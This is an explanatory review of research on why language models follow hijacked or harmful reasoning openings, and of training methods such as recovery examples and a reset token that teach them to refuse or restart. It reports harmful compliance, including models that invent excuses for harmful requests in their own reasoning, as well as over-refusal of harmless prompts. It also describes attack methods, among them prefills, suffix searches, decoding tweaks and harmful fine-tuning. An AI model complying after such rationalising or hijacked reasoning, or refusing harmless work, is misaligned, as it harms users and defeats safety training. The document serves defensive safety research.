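# Training reasoning models to recover from harmful or hijacked reasoning prefixes

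## Reasoning prefixes and why models follow a bad one

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking before it answers. This thinking, known as the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words and is usually much longer than the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models, whose weights anyone can download, work this way. Writing out intermediate steps helps with mathematics and programming, but it also creates a weakness, because whoever controls the opening of the trace can often steer the answer, even getting the model to help with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

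Since 2024 several research groups have tried to remove this weakness through training. They take output that has already gone wrong and train the model to correct it, either by continuing from that output or by imitating a repair. A reasoning prefix is the opening stretch of a trace, from which the model continues, and recovery means reaching a safe and helpful answer after a flawed prefix. Researchers call a model's safety alignment shallow when training has changed mainly its first few output tokens, and deep when the model can still recover after a harmful opening.

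### How earlier text conditions what follows

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in everything written so far (the user's request plus its own output up to that point) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a request $x$ and output tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

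$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it, and the calculation includes no record of who wrote them. If somebody overwrites the first fifty tokens, the model computes the fifty-first from the new text in the same way. The model also learned its probabilities largely by predicting ordinary documents, where a paragraph that plans something is usually followed by one that develops the plan. The most likely continuation of a bad opening is therefore text that keeps following it.

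Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, measured how much the opening matters when the model writes it unaided. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition mathematics problems from two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They cut each trace after its first reasoning step, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one at the end of the full trace. When the 7-billion model's early answer was wrong, its final accuracy was about 40% lower, and the other model showed the same pattern. The gap remained after the researchers sorted the problems by difficulty, at 33% on the easier ones and 43% on the hardest, so it does not seem to arise only because models tend to get both answers wrong on hard problems.

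Their second test comes closer to showing cause and effect. They took a correct write-up, deleted the sentences that revealed the result, changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or by 10, and placed the text at the start of the trace. The 7-billion-parameter model got 94.8% of problems right after the unaltered version and 28.5% after the altered one. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. All the reasoning around the changed number was still sound, and the models had room to check it.

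### Where a bad opening comes from

A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of its output, so that the model continues from it. Developers use prefills for harmless reasons, and Anthropic's October 2025 documentation recommended them for skipping preambles and keeping answers in a fixed format. An attacker can also put a prefill into the reasoning trace of a model given a harmful request. The result is hijacked reasoning, which is a trace that an attacker has written or steered, in part or in whole.

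Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can do this, because they control all the text it continues from. Commercial services are more restrictive than the literature sometimes suggests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, which introduced the RECAP training method, that commercial interfaces widely support prefilling the chain of thought, and they cite Anthropic's documentation. But that documentation limits prefills to modes without extended thinking, so a Claude user could prefill the start of the answer but not the trace. Claude 4.6 and later models accept no prefill at all, according to a release note from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out a less direct route in *How Well Can Reasoning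 Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*: some models search the web or run code while they think, and a hostile page can put its text into the middle of the trace.

An attacker can also attack through the request instead of editing the trace. A jailbreak is a message written to get around safety training, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play or disguising it as a coding task. If it succeeds, the model writes the compliant opening itself and continues from it as it would from a prefill.

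A model's own reasoning can lead it to a harmful answer without an attacker. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave plainly harmful requests, without any trick, to open models before and after reasoning training on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before that training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, the trace contained at least one sentence that made up an excuse for the request, such as the guess that a user asking how to steal card details must be a security professional testing defences. More than 85% of these traces also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, so the models usually recognised the harm and answered anyway.

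Mathematical reasoning fails in a similar way. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a study of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, found that errors often emerge early and spread through steps that are each locally coherent, and that the model can sometimes still reach the right answer from the same intermediate point. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied safety reasoning that opens with a sensible analysis and drifts step by step into compliance with a harmful request. They found the opposite drift on harmless requests, where a small misplaced doubt grows until the model refuses. Because they selected traces that began well and ended badly, their curves show how the drift proceeds but not how common it is.

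Any measure of recovery has to account for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would never follow a harmful opening. For harmful requests, researchers mostly use two measures. The safety score is the percentage of answers that a judge, usually another language model, rates safe. The attack success rate is the percentage of attacked requests that yield a harmful answer. The two would add up to 100 with the same prompts and the same judge, but judges and cut-offs differ from paper to paper. Yong and Bach had a model grade harmfulness from 1 to 5 and set the cut-off at 2. They report an attack success rate, although their experiment involved no attack. Both measures usually cover only the final answer, so a trace full of harmful detail that ends in a polite refusal counts as safe.

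### Why ordinary training rarely includes a bad opening

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example texts, adjusting its parameters so that each token in an example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. A typical safety example contains a harmful request, a reasoning trace that identifies the danger, and a short refusal. This training helps considerably with plain requests. Yong and Bach got refusal rates above 95% from a 7-billion-parameter model by adding as few as 50 safety examples to its reasoning training. But the reasoning in such examples is sound throughout, so the model gets no practice in continuing from bad reasoning. Zhu and colleagues write that the approach gives "no training signals for how to recover from a mistake".

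Reinforcement learning uses the model's own output in place of examples. For each prompt the model samples a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, and a program or a judge model scores each one, commonly on the final answer alone. The update then makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, a rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

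$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rollout that goes wrong and recovers earns the same reward as one that never went wrong, so this training does reinforce recovery whenever recovery turns up in the sample. It seldom turns up, because the model samples its own openings, and a model that is already good at the task rarely samples a bad one.

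Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, studied why models learn little from math problems they almost always solve. If every rollout in a group succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a right-or-wrong reward and success probability $p$, the learning signal scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.22 when it succeeds 95% of the time. They sampled 128 rollouts for each of 7,500 training questions and found 2,147 questions with between one and seven failures. Training used groups of 16, so a question that the model fails once in 128 attempts will produce a group with no failures about 88% of the time.

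They then cut off the failed rollouts partway and had the model continue from there. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, against 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the full training set. The trained model followed correct early steps a little less faithfully. Safety training probably runs into the same shortage, because once a model refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, its rollouts hardly ever contain the kind of opening an attacker would supply.

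### Starting from another model's reasoning

Before training anything, Peng and colleagues tested six open models from 2025 on StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts. Five were much smaller Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The sixth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, was trained differently. The least safe of the six was the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, and the safest distilled model was the one with 32 billion. The researchers took the first 200 words of each of these two models' reasoning traces, inserted them at the start of the other models' traces, let each model continue to a final answer, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer was safe. An appendix repeats the experiment on 500 mathematics problems, measuring accuracy instead.

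| Model that continues | Safety score, no prefill | after 1.5B opening | after 32B opening | Maths accuracy, no prefill | after 1.5B opening | after 32B opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 91.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 91.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 92.4 |
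| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 | 89.8 | 82.8 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Peng and colleagues report that, in the safety columns, the unsafe opening cut the other distilled models' scores by 36.4% on average and the safe opening raised them by 91.7%. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the second is a poor summary because the smallest model inflates it. That model's score rose 265%, from 14.01 to 51.12, and without it the average rise is about 34%. In points, the two effects are nearly the same size, roughly 21 down and 20 up.

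The 32-billion-parameter model, the safest of its family, lost more than half its score after the unsafe opening and finished below the 8-billion and 14-billion models. The scores of the two models that supplied the openings hardly changed when they continued from their own 200 words, which suggests that the damage comes mostly from the content of the inserted text and little from the act of inserting it. Every model that inherited the unsafe opening still scored above the 14.01 of the model that wrote it. Models therefore recover somewhat without being trained to, but far too little to reach the scores they would have had on their own.

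Qwen3-4B is unusual because its safety score fell with both openings. Without a supplied opening it scored 95.21, higher than either model that supplied one. The "safe" opening came from a model that scored 72.20, so following it would give Qwen3-4B a score between the two. A difference in style between the two model families could also have contributed. The safety experiment has no run in which Qwen3-4B continues from its own opening, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

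In mathematics, the strong opening nearly erased the differences between models. All five scored between 91.2% and 92.4% after it, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion-parameter model had done unaided. Part of the gain probably comes from direct help with the problem, since the start of a good solution may already contain the plan and some of the working, while the start of a refusal contains nothing comparable. The weak opening lowered mathematics scores by 1 to 7 points, much less than the drops in safety.

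A reasoning opening can also make a model more or less likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the 32-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from 97.2 to 88.0 when it continued from Qwen3-4B's reasoning. When Qwen3-4B continued from the larger model's reasoning, its score rose from 84.0 to 93.2. The XSTest results include the missing control, in which Qwen3-4B continued from its own opening and scored 84.8, almost unchanged.

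### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

A model might follow a bad opening because it cannot tell that the opening is bad. Yang and colleagues tested this on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer. They first showed a model the question with one of these thoughts and asked whether the thought was useful. Then they placed the same thought inside the model's own trace, let the model continue thinking, and checked whether it still solved the problem. They mainly tested five open models from 2025, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters compared with the original's 671 billion.

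The models were good at the first task, and larger ones were better. Only the wrong-answer thoughts gave them serious trouble, understandably, since spotting the error means checking the whole solution. Every model did badly on the second task. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The fall was among the steepest for unrelated reasoning, which the larger models had recognised almost perfectly when asked. The comparison makes recognition look somewhat easier than it is in practice, because the researchers asked the model a pointed question, such as whether the thought had solved the given question or a different one, and a model in the middle of a trace has no such prompt. Still, a lack of relevant knowledge cannot explain the poor results on the second task.

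When the researchers injected only the first tenth of an unrelated thought, the smallest distilled model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other model families, scores also stayed flat or fell as model size increased. To find out why, the researchers read 30 failures and 30 successes from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of the failures, the model continued in the style of the injected text. In 29, it rechecked its work at least once, but on the wrong question. Among the successes, 16 traces contained a sentence identifying the change of subject, 9 returned to the original question only in the final answer, and 5 were lucky guesses.

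A standing instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts had little effect, changing accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the injected text with a short sentence expressing doubt raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for wrong-answer thoughts and full-length thoughts about an altered question. Even so, accuracy on those two kinds was at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

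Yang and colleagues also tried a harmful version. The user asked an innocent question, and the injected thought contained a harmful question and a short justification for answering it. In each of the three families, the smallest model gave harmful answers least often. When the researchers moved nearly the same text into the user's message, the order reversed for the distilled DeepSeek models, with the larger ones resisting better. Ordinary jailbreak tests can therefore rank models' safety in the opposite order from a test that writes into the trace. The researchers could not run either injection test on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading commercial models of the time, because outsiders had no access to those models' thinking.

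## Training a chat model to refuse after a harmful opening

Training models on harmful openings began with chat models, which answer directly without a separate reasoning trace. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) retrained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, to refuse a harmful request even after its answer had begun to comply. They also studied Google's Gemma. The harmful opening in these experiments is the start of the answer the user reads. The peer-reviewed version, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), includes more attacks and broader tests of the model's abilities. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

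To measure the depth of safety alignment, the researchers compare each chat model with its base model, the same network before safety training, when it has only learned to predict text. This paper introduced the terms shallow and deep safety alignment. In a shallowly aligned model, training has changed the base model's predictions just enough to start a refusal. Such a model can pass ordinary safety tests because it writes its own opening, but it fails when something else supplies a different one.

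### Evidence that safety training changes only the first few tokens

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Gemma's chat version begins with "I am unable" for 96.7% of them. To test the effect of these phrases, Qi and colleagues took the base models, which comply with most harmful requests, placed a refusal phrase at the start of their answers and let them continue. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the resulting harmfulness rates are not comparable with those of Yong and Bach.

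| Phrase placed at the start of the answer | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A two-word phrase removed at least three quarters of the harmful answers, and the longest phrase brought both base models close to the chat models, which score 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) with no phrase supplied. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give the refused help, and the base models had learned this pattern from ordinary documents. Safety training could therefore make a base model look safe just by raising the probability of a refusal phrase. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but not whether the training at Meta and Google used it.

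For that, the researchers measured where in an answer the chat model and the base model differ. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, and then ran both models over the same text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token, $P$ and $Q$, are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

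The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. $P$ is the chat model's next-token distribution and $Q$ is the base model's, with both models given the same request and the same harmful answer up to that position. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero. Suppose, to simplify, that the next token either starts a refusal or continues the harmful answer. If the chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.7. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, it is about 0.005.

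For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions are close to those of a model with no safety training. Part of this pattern may have little to do with safety. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who saw the difference between aligned and base models fade with length in text unrelated to harmful requests.

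A behavioural test gives firmer evidence. For each request, the researchers started the chat model's answer with the opening tokens of a harmful answer and had it continue. Without these tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced no harmful answers. With 5 tokens, it produced them for 42.1% of requests, and with 40 tokens, for 57.0%. The rate was about 48% at both 80 and 160 tokens. Most of the increase came from the first few tokens, as one would expect if the safety training had mainly taught the model how to begin. The model did not fail every time, either because the training had some effect beyond the opening or because even the base model would not always have complied.

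Shallow alignment may also explain several attacks that look unrelated. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes an agreeable opening likely when added to the end of a harmful request. The search usually targets only the opening, and the rest of the harmful answer tends to follow. In another attack, the attacker changes the decoding settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token, and samples many answers until one does not start with a refusal.

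Fine-tuning can do the same damage by changing the model's parameters. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The first few tokens of those answers had the highest loss and the largest gradients (the gradient determines the size and direction of each change to the parameters), so the updates most strongly affected the refusal openings that kept the model safe.

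### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. Safety training aims to make the left-hand side small, and it can do so by shrinking the first factor alone. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never gives the harmful answer on its own but always completes it once someone else has supplied the first token. Ordinary training doesn't penalise this solution, because it doesn't specify how far into an answer the safety should reach.

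Supervised fine-tuning misses the second factor because people write its examples, and nobody asked to demonstrate a refusal would naturally write the first half of a harmful answer before refusing. Reinforcement learning misses it because a model that already opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening. Kim and colleagues later measured the same shortage in mathematics. Qi and colleagues note the connection to exploration in reinforcement learning, the problem of getting a model to try things it would not normally do, but leave it for others to pursue.

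### Safety recovery examples

Their remedy is to assemble the missing examples with software. Each example starts from a triplet $(x,h,r)$ of a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal. The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing set of people's attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and made sure that none appeared in the test benchmarks. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy whose safety they had removed by fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers.

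To turn a triplet into a training example, the software cuts the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and appends the refusal. Given the request and the truncated answer, the model learns to produce the refusal. The cut can fall in the middle of a phrase, and no linking sentence introduces the refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that the resulting text is incoherent. They think this makes the examples useful, because neither human writers nor the model's own sampling would produce them.

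The full training objective adds a second set of examples, made from harmless requests:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

$D_H$ is the set of 256 triplets, $h_{\le k}$ is the harmful answer cut off after $k$ tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after the harmful opening. The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so training never rewards the model for writing them.

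The second term uses harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, with answers $y'$ that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote. Training on these answers preserves the model's normal behaviour while it learns to refuse. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each batch contains 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Ten passes over the 256 safety triplets take only 160 updates.

The software sets $k$ to 0 for half of the safety examples and draws it uniformly at random from 1 to 100 for the other half. It draws again on each pass, so one triplet can yield many different examples and the model cannot learn to expect the refusal at a fixed position. When $k=0$, there is no harmful opening and the refusal directly follows the request. These examples are included so that the model keeps refusing from the first word instead of learning to refuse only after harmful text.

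In a hypothetical example, a harmful request is paired with a 240-token harmful answer and a 30-token refusal that begins "I cannot". If the software draws $k=7$, the model reads the request and the first seven tokens of the harmful answer, and its target is the refusal. Before this training, it might give the refusal's first token a probability of only 0.02, because continuing the harmful answer is far more natural. It might give each of the other 29 tokens 0.99, because a refusal is easy to continue once it has started, as the experiment with base models showed. The first token then contributes $-\log 0.02\approx 3.9$ to the loss and the other 29 contribute about 0.3 in total, so the training mainly pushes the model to start refusing. If the training raises the first token's probability to 0.9, that token's contribution drops to about 0.1.

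### Results after retraining

The test reused the harmful answers written by the jailbroken GPT-3.5. These came from a different model than the harmful answers in training and responded to different requests, so the retrained model could not succeed by memorising its examples. Qi and colleagues also trained versions with lower values of $C$, the maximum $k$. The columns below give the attack success rate for the original chat model and each retrained version. The last row gives the AlpacaEval score, which measures general helpfulness by how often a judge prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

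| Harmful tokens placed in the answer | Original model | Retrained, $C=5$ | Retrained, $C=25$ | Retrained, $C=50$ | Retrained, $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 30.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 160 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 22.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
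| AlpacaEval score | 51.8 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 |

In the main version, with $C=100$, attack success fell by a factor of 12 to 18 for openings of 5 to 40 tokens. With $C=5$, the protection held at 5 tokens, was weaker at 10 and had mostly gone by 40. With $C=25$, attacks with 160-token openings, more than six times the longest in training, succeeded about half as often as against the original model. Recovery therefore extends past the trained length but weakens with distance, so a developer who wants recovery at some depth should probably train at that depth. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a defence labelled Deep Alignment, probably training of this kind, refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

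The researchers also varied the share of safety examples that have a harmful opening. Attack success after 160 tokens was 14.8% when a quarter of the examples had one, 6.7% when half did and 5.2% when all did. The AlpacaEval score fell from 51.2 to 49.5 to 48.7 across these settings. The model that saw no ordinary refusals in this training still refused every plain harmful request, presumably because Llama-2-7B-Chat already did so. A model without prior safety training might need ordinary refusals much more. RECAP, a reinforcement learning method, also has a setting for the share of flawed openings.

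A KL measurement on the retrained model showed larger differences from the base model at later tokens than before. The researchers warn that this alone does not prove greater safety, since the measure registers how much two models differ without regard to whether the change is for the better. They rely on the attacks for that, including several that no training example resembled:

| Attack | Test requests | Original model, attack success (%) | Retrained model (%) |
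|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix attack | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied decoding settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied decoding settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Request disguised as code | not stated | 82.5 | 53.5 |
| Jailbreak messages shared online | not stated | 4.0 | 0 |

These figures are close to a worst case for the attacks. For the suffix attack, the researchers ran the search ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful runs. For the decoding attack, they sampled an answer at each of many settings and kept the most harmful one. Recovery training helped a great deal against the decoding attack, which succeeds when the model happens to produce a bad opening, much like those in the training examples. It helped least against requests disguised as code, more than half of which still succeeded. A disguised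 request may give the model no clear sign that anything is wrong, in which case practice at recovering would help little.

The suffix search ran against the retrained model itself, but it still aimed to produce an agreeable opening. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for a suffix that also keeps the harmful answer going past the point where the model tends to switch to a refusal, and the experiment did not test this. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may fail against attacks adapted to them, and they do not present the retrained model as a general defence.

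General ability barely changed. The AlpacaEval score fell by 2.3 points, and scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by between −0.4 and +1.3 points. None of the six tests measures over-refusal, the most likely side effect of training a model to break off and refuse. The 64 harmless examples in each batch should limit over-refusal, but they all begin normally, so the model gets no practice in continuing a harmless answer that looks suspicious partway through.

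A later paper, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), supports the basic finding with other training methods. Adding harmful openings to the training data made models clearly more robust than the same method without them. Supervised fine-tuning gained more from this than direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The proposed explanation is that the latter does not teach the model the preferred tokens, here the refusal, very effectively.

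### Limits of the experiment

Qi and colleagues retrained a model that Meta had already aligned, because the data and procedure behind Llama-2's safety training are not public. They call this approach inherently sub-optimal. It also means the experiment cannot show whether the recovery examples taught the model a new behavior or extended one it already had. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused plain harmful requests reliably, and its own refusals served as the training targets, so it may only have had to learn to give its usual refusals after a harmful opening. It is unknown whether the same 256 triplets would work as well on a model with weak safety training. The published results for this method cover only this 7-billion-parameter model, although the first author also released a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 "With Deeper Safety Alignment" on Hugging Face.

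Anyone who can fine-tune the model can still undo much of the gain. After training on 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, against 88.9% for the original. The protection lasted better under harmless fine-tuning. Training on dialogue summaries raised the original model's rate to 23.4% but left the recovery-trained model at 2.1%. The researchers' separate remedy for harmful fine-tuning penalises changes to the first five tokens, and it held the original model's rate at 4.6% after the same 100 harmful examples. However, it requires control over the fine-tuning process, so it could protect a company's fine-tuning service but not a model whose weights anyone can download.

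Applying the method to a reasoning model raises problems of length and content. The longest harmful opening in the tests was 160 tokens, shorter than the 200-word openings that Peng and colleagues inserted and far shorter than a full reasoning trace. The gradual drift that Zhu and colleagues studied is also harder to spot than the start of a plainly harmful answer. Finally, the training teaches recovery only through refusal, so it includes no examples of a needlessly suspicious opening followed by a helpful answer.

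Even when the retrained model refuses after 40 harmful tokens, it cannot remove those tokens, so the user still receives them.

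## Training a chat model to discard its answer and start again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained chat models to discard a harmful opening and start again. With their method, called Backtracking, a model learns to emit a special reset token when its partial answer has become unsafe. The software that runs the model then returns only the text after that token.

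They argue that no safety dataset can cover every way of asking for harm, and they hypothesise that a model can judge a partly written answer more easily than it can avoid starting a bad one. The trained model in effect reclassifies its answer at every token. Yang and colleagues later found that reasoning models recognise a bad thought far better than they recover from it. This favours a method in which the model needs to produce only one token to act on what it has recognised.

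### Building the training pairs

Zhang and colleagues started from base models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, because the chat versions had already gone through heavy safety training on private data, which would have obscured the effect of the new method. Backtracking therefore had to work without the prior safety training that Qi and colleagues' model had.

Each safety example consists of a prompt $x$, a safe answer $s$ and an unsafe answer $h$. The researchers took these from a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. They used Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, to keep only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which removed about 90% of the data and left 1,367 pairs. They added 12,260 pairs from general conversations to preserve helpfulness. In early experiments, an equal mix of safety and general data had made the models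 much less helpful and not noticeably safer.

The software cuts the unsafe answer at random places until Llama Guard 2 classifies the part before the cut as unsafe. Cutting too early would teach the model to reset before anything unsafe had appeared, while cutting too late would teach it to waste tokens before resetting. Qi and colleagues cut their harmful answers at random without this check.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. With $\rho$ for the reset token and $h_{\le k}$ for the unsafe answer cut off after $k$ tokens, the loss on the safety examples is

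$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\rho\,s\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe opening, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe tokens are only context, as in Qi and colleagues' objective.

The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference optimisation that makes a preferred output $y_w$ more probable relative to a rejected one $y_l$. The loss for one pair is

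$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy.

In the pairs that encourage resetting, the preferred output is the unsafe opening, the reset token and the safe answer, and the rejected output is the complete unsafe answer. Both begin with the same text, so the probability of the unsafe opening cancels out, and the bracket becomes

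$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\rho\,s\mid x,h_{\le k})}{\pi_0(\rho\,s\mid x,h_{\le k})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})}{\pi_0(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})}$$

The loss therefore depends only on what the model does at the point where the unsafe answer is cut off. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reset there, and DPO also penalises continuing the unsafe answer.

Other pairs are meant to discourage needless resets. The preferred output is a safe answer, and the rejected output is the start of that answer followed by the reset token and an unsafe answer. These pairs probably discourage resets only weakly, because the model can satisfy them by making the unsafe answer improbable while still resetting freely. A rejected output that resets and then gives another safe answer would penalize the reset itself. Zhang and colleagues mention that option but did not try it.

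### Safety, helpfulness and the cost of false resets

The test set had 1,033 harmful prompts from four public benchmarks, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. MT-Bench measures helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The comparison models were trained on the same data but had no reset token.

| Training | Gemma, unsafe answers (%) | Gemma, MT-Bench | Llama, unsafe answers (%) | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
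| Supervised only, no reset token | 10.6 | 5.05 | 5.3 | 6.67 |
| Supervised only, with reset token | 9.0 | 4.88 | 4.8 | 6.82 |
| Supervised and DPO, no reset token | 10.8 | 5.20 | 5.2 | 6.68 |
| Supervised and DPO, with reset token | 6.1 | 4.96 | 1.5 | 7.12 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone changed little because the models hardly used the reset token. Gemma reset on 2.4% of the safety prompts and Llama on 0.2%. Adding DPO raised these rates to 60.6% and 49.9%. DPO without the reset token did not improve safety, so the gain came from combining DPO with the token.

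Llama's score improved from 5.2% to 1.5%, a factor of about three and a half. The abstract describes a fourfold improvement, from 6.1% to 1.5%, but 6.1% is the score of the reset-trained Gemma. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), has the same figures. Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, chose the cuts and also judged the test answers, so any harm it misses would be missing from both the training and the score. On MT-Bench, Gemma scored slightly lower and Llama higher, so there was no consistent loss of helpfulness, but MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal.

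Llama reset on half of the harmful prompts, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty. Many of the resets must therefore have discarded safe text, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the model refuses, resets and refuses again in different words. They also show the opposite error, in which the model never resets while writing a threatening message for a user who claims to be a film director.

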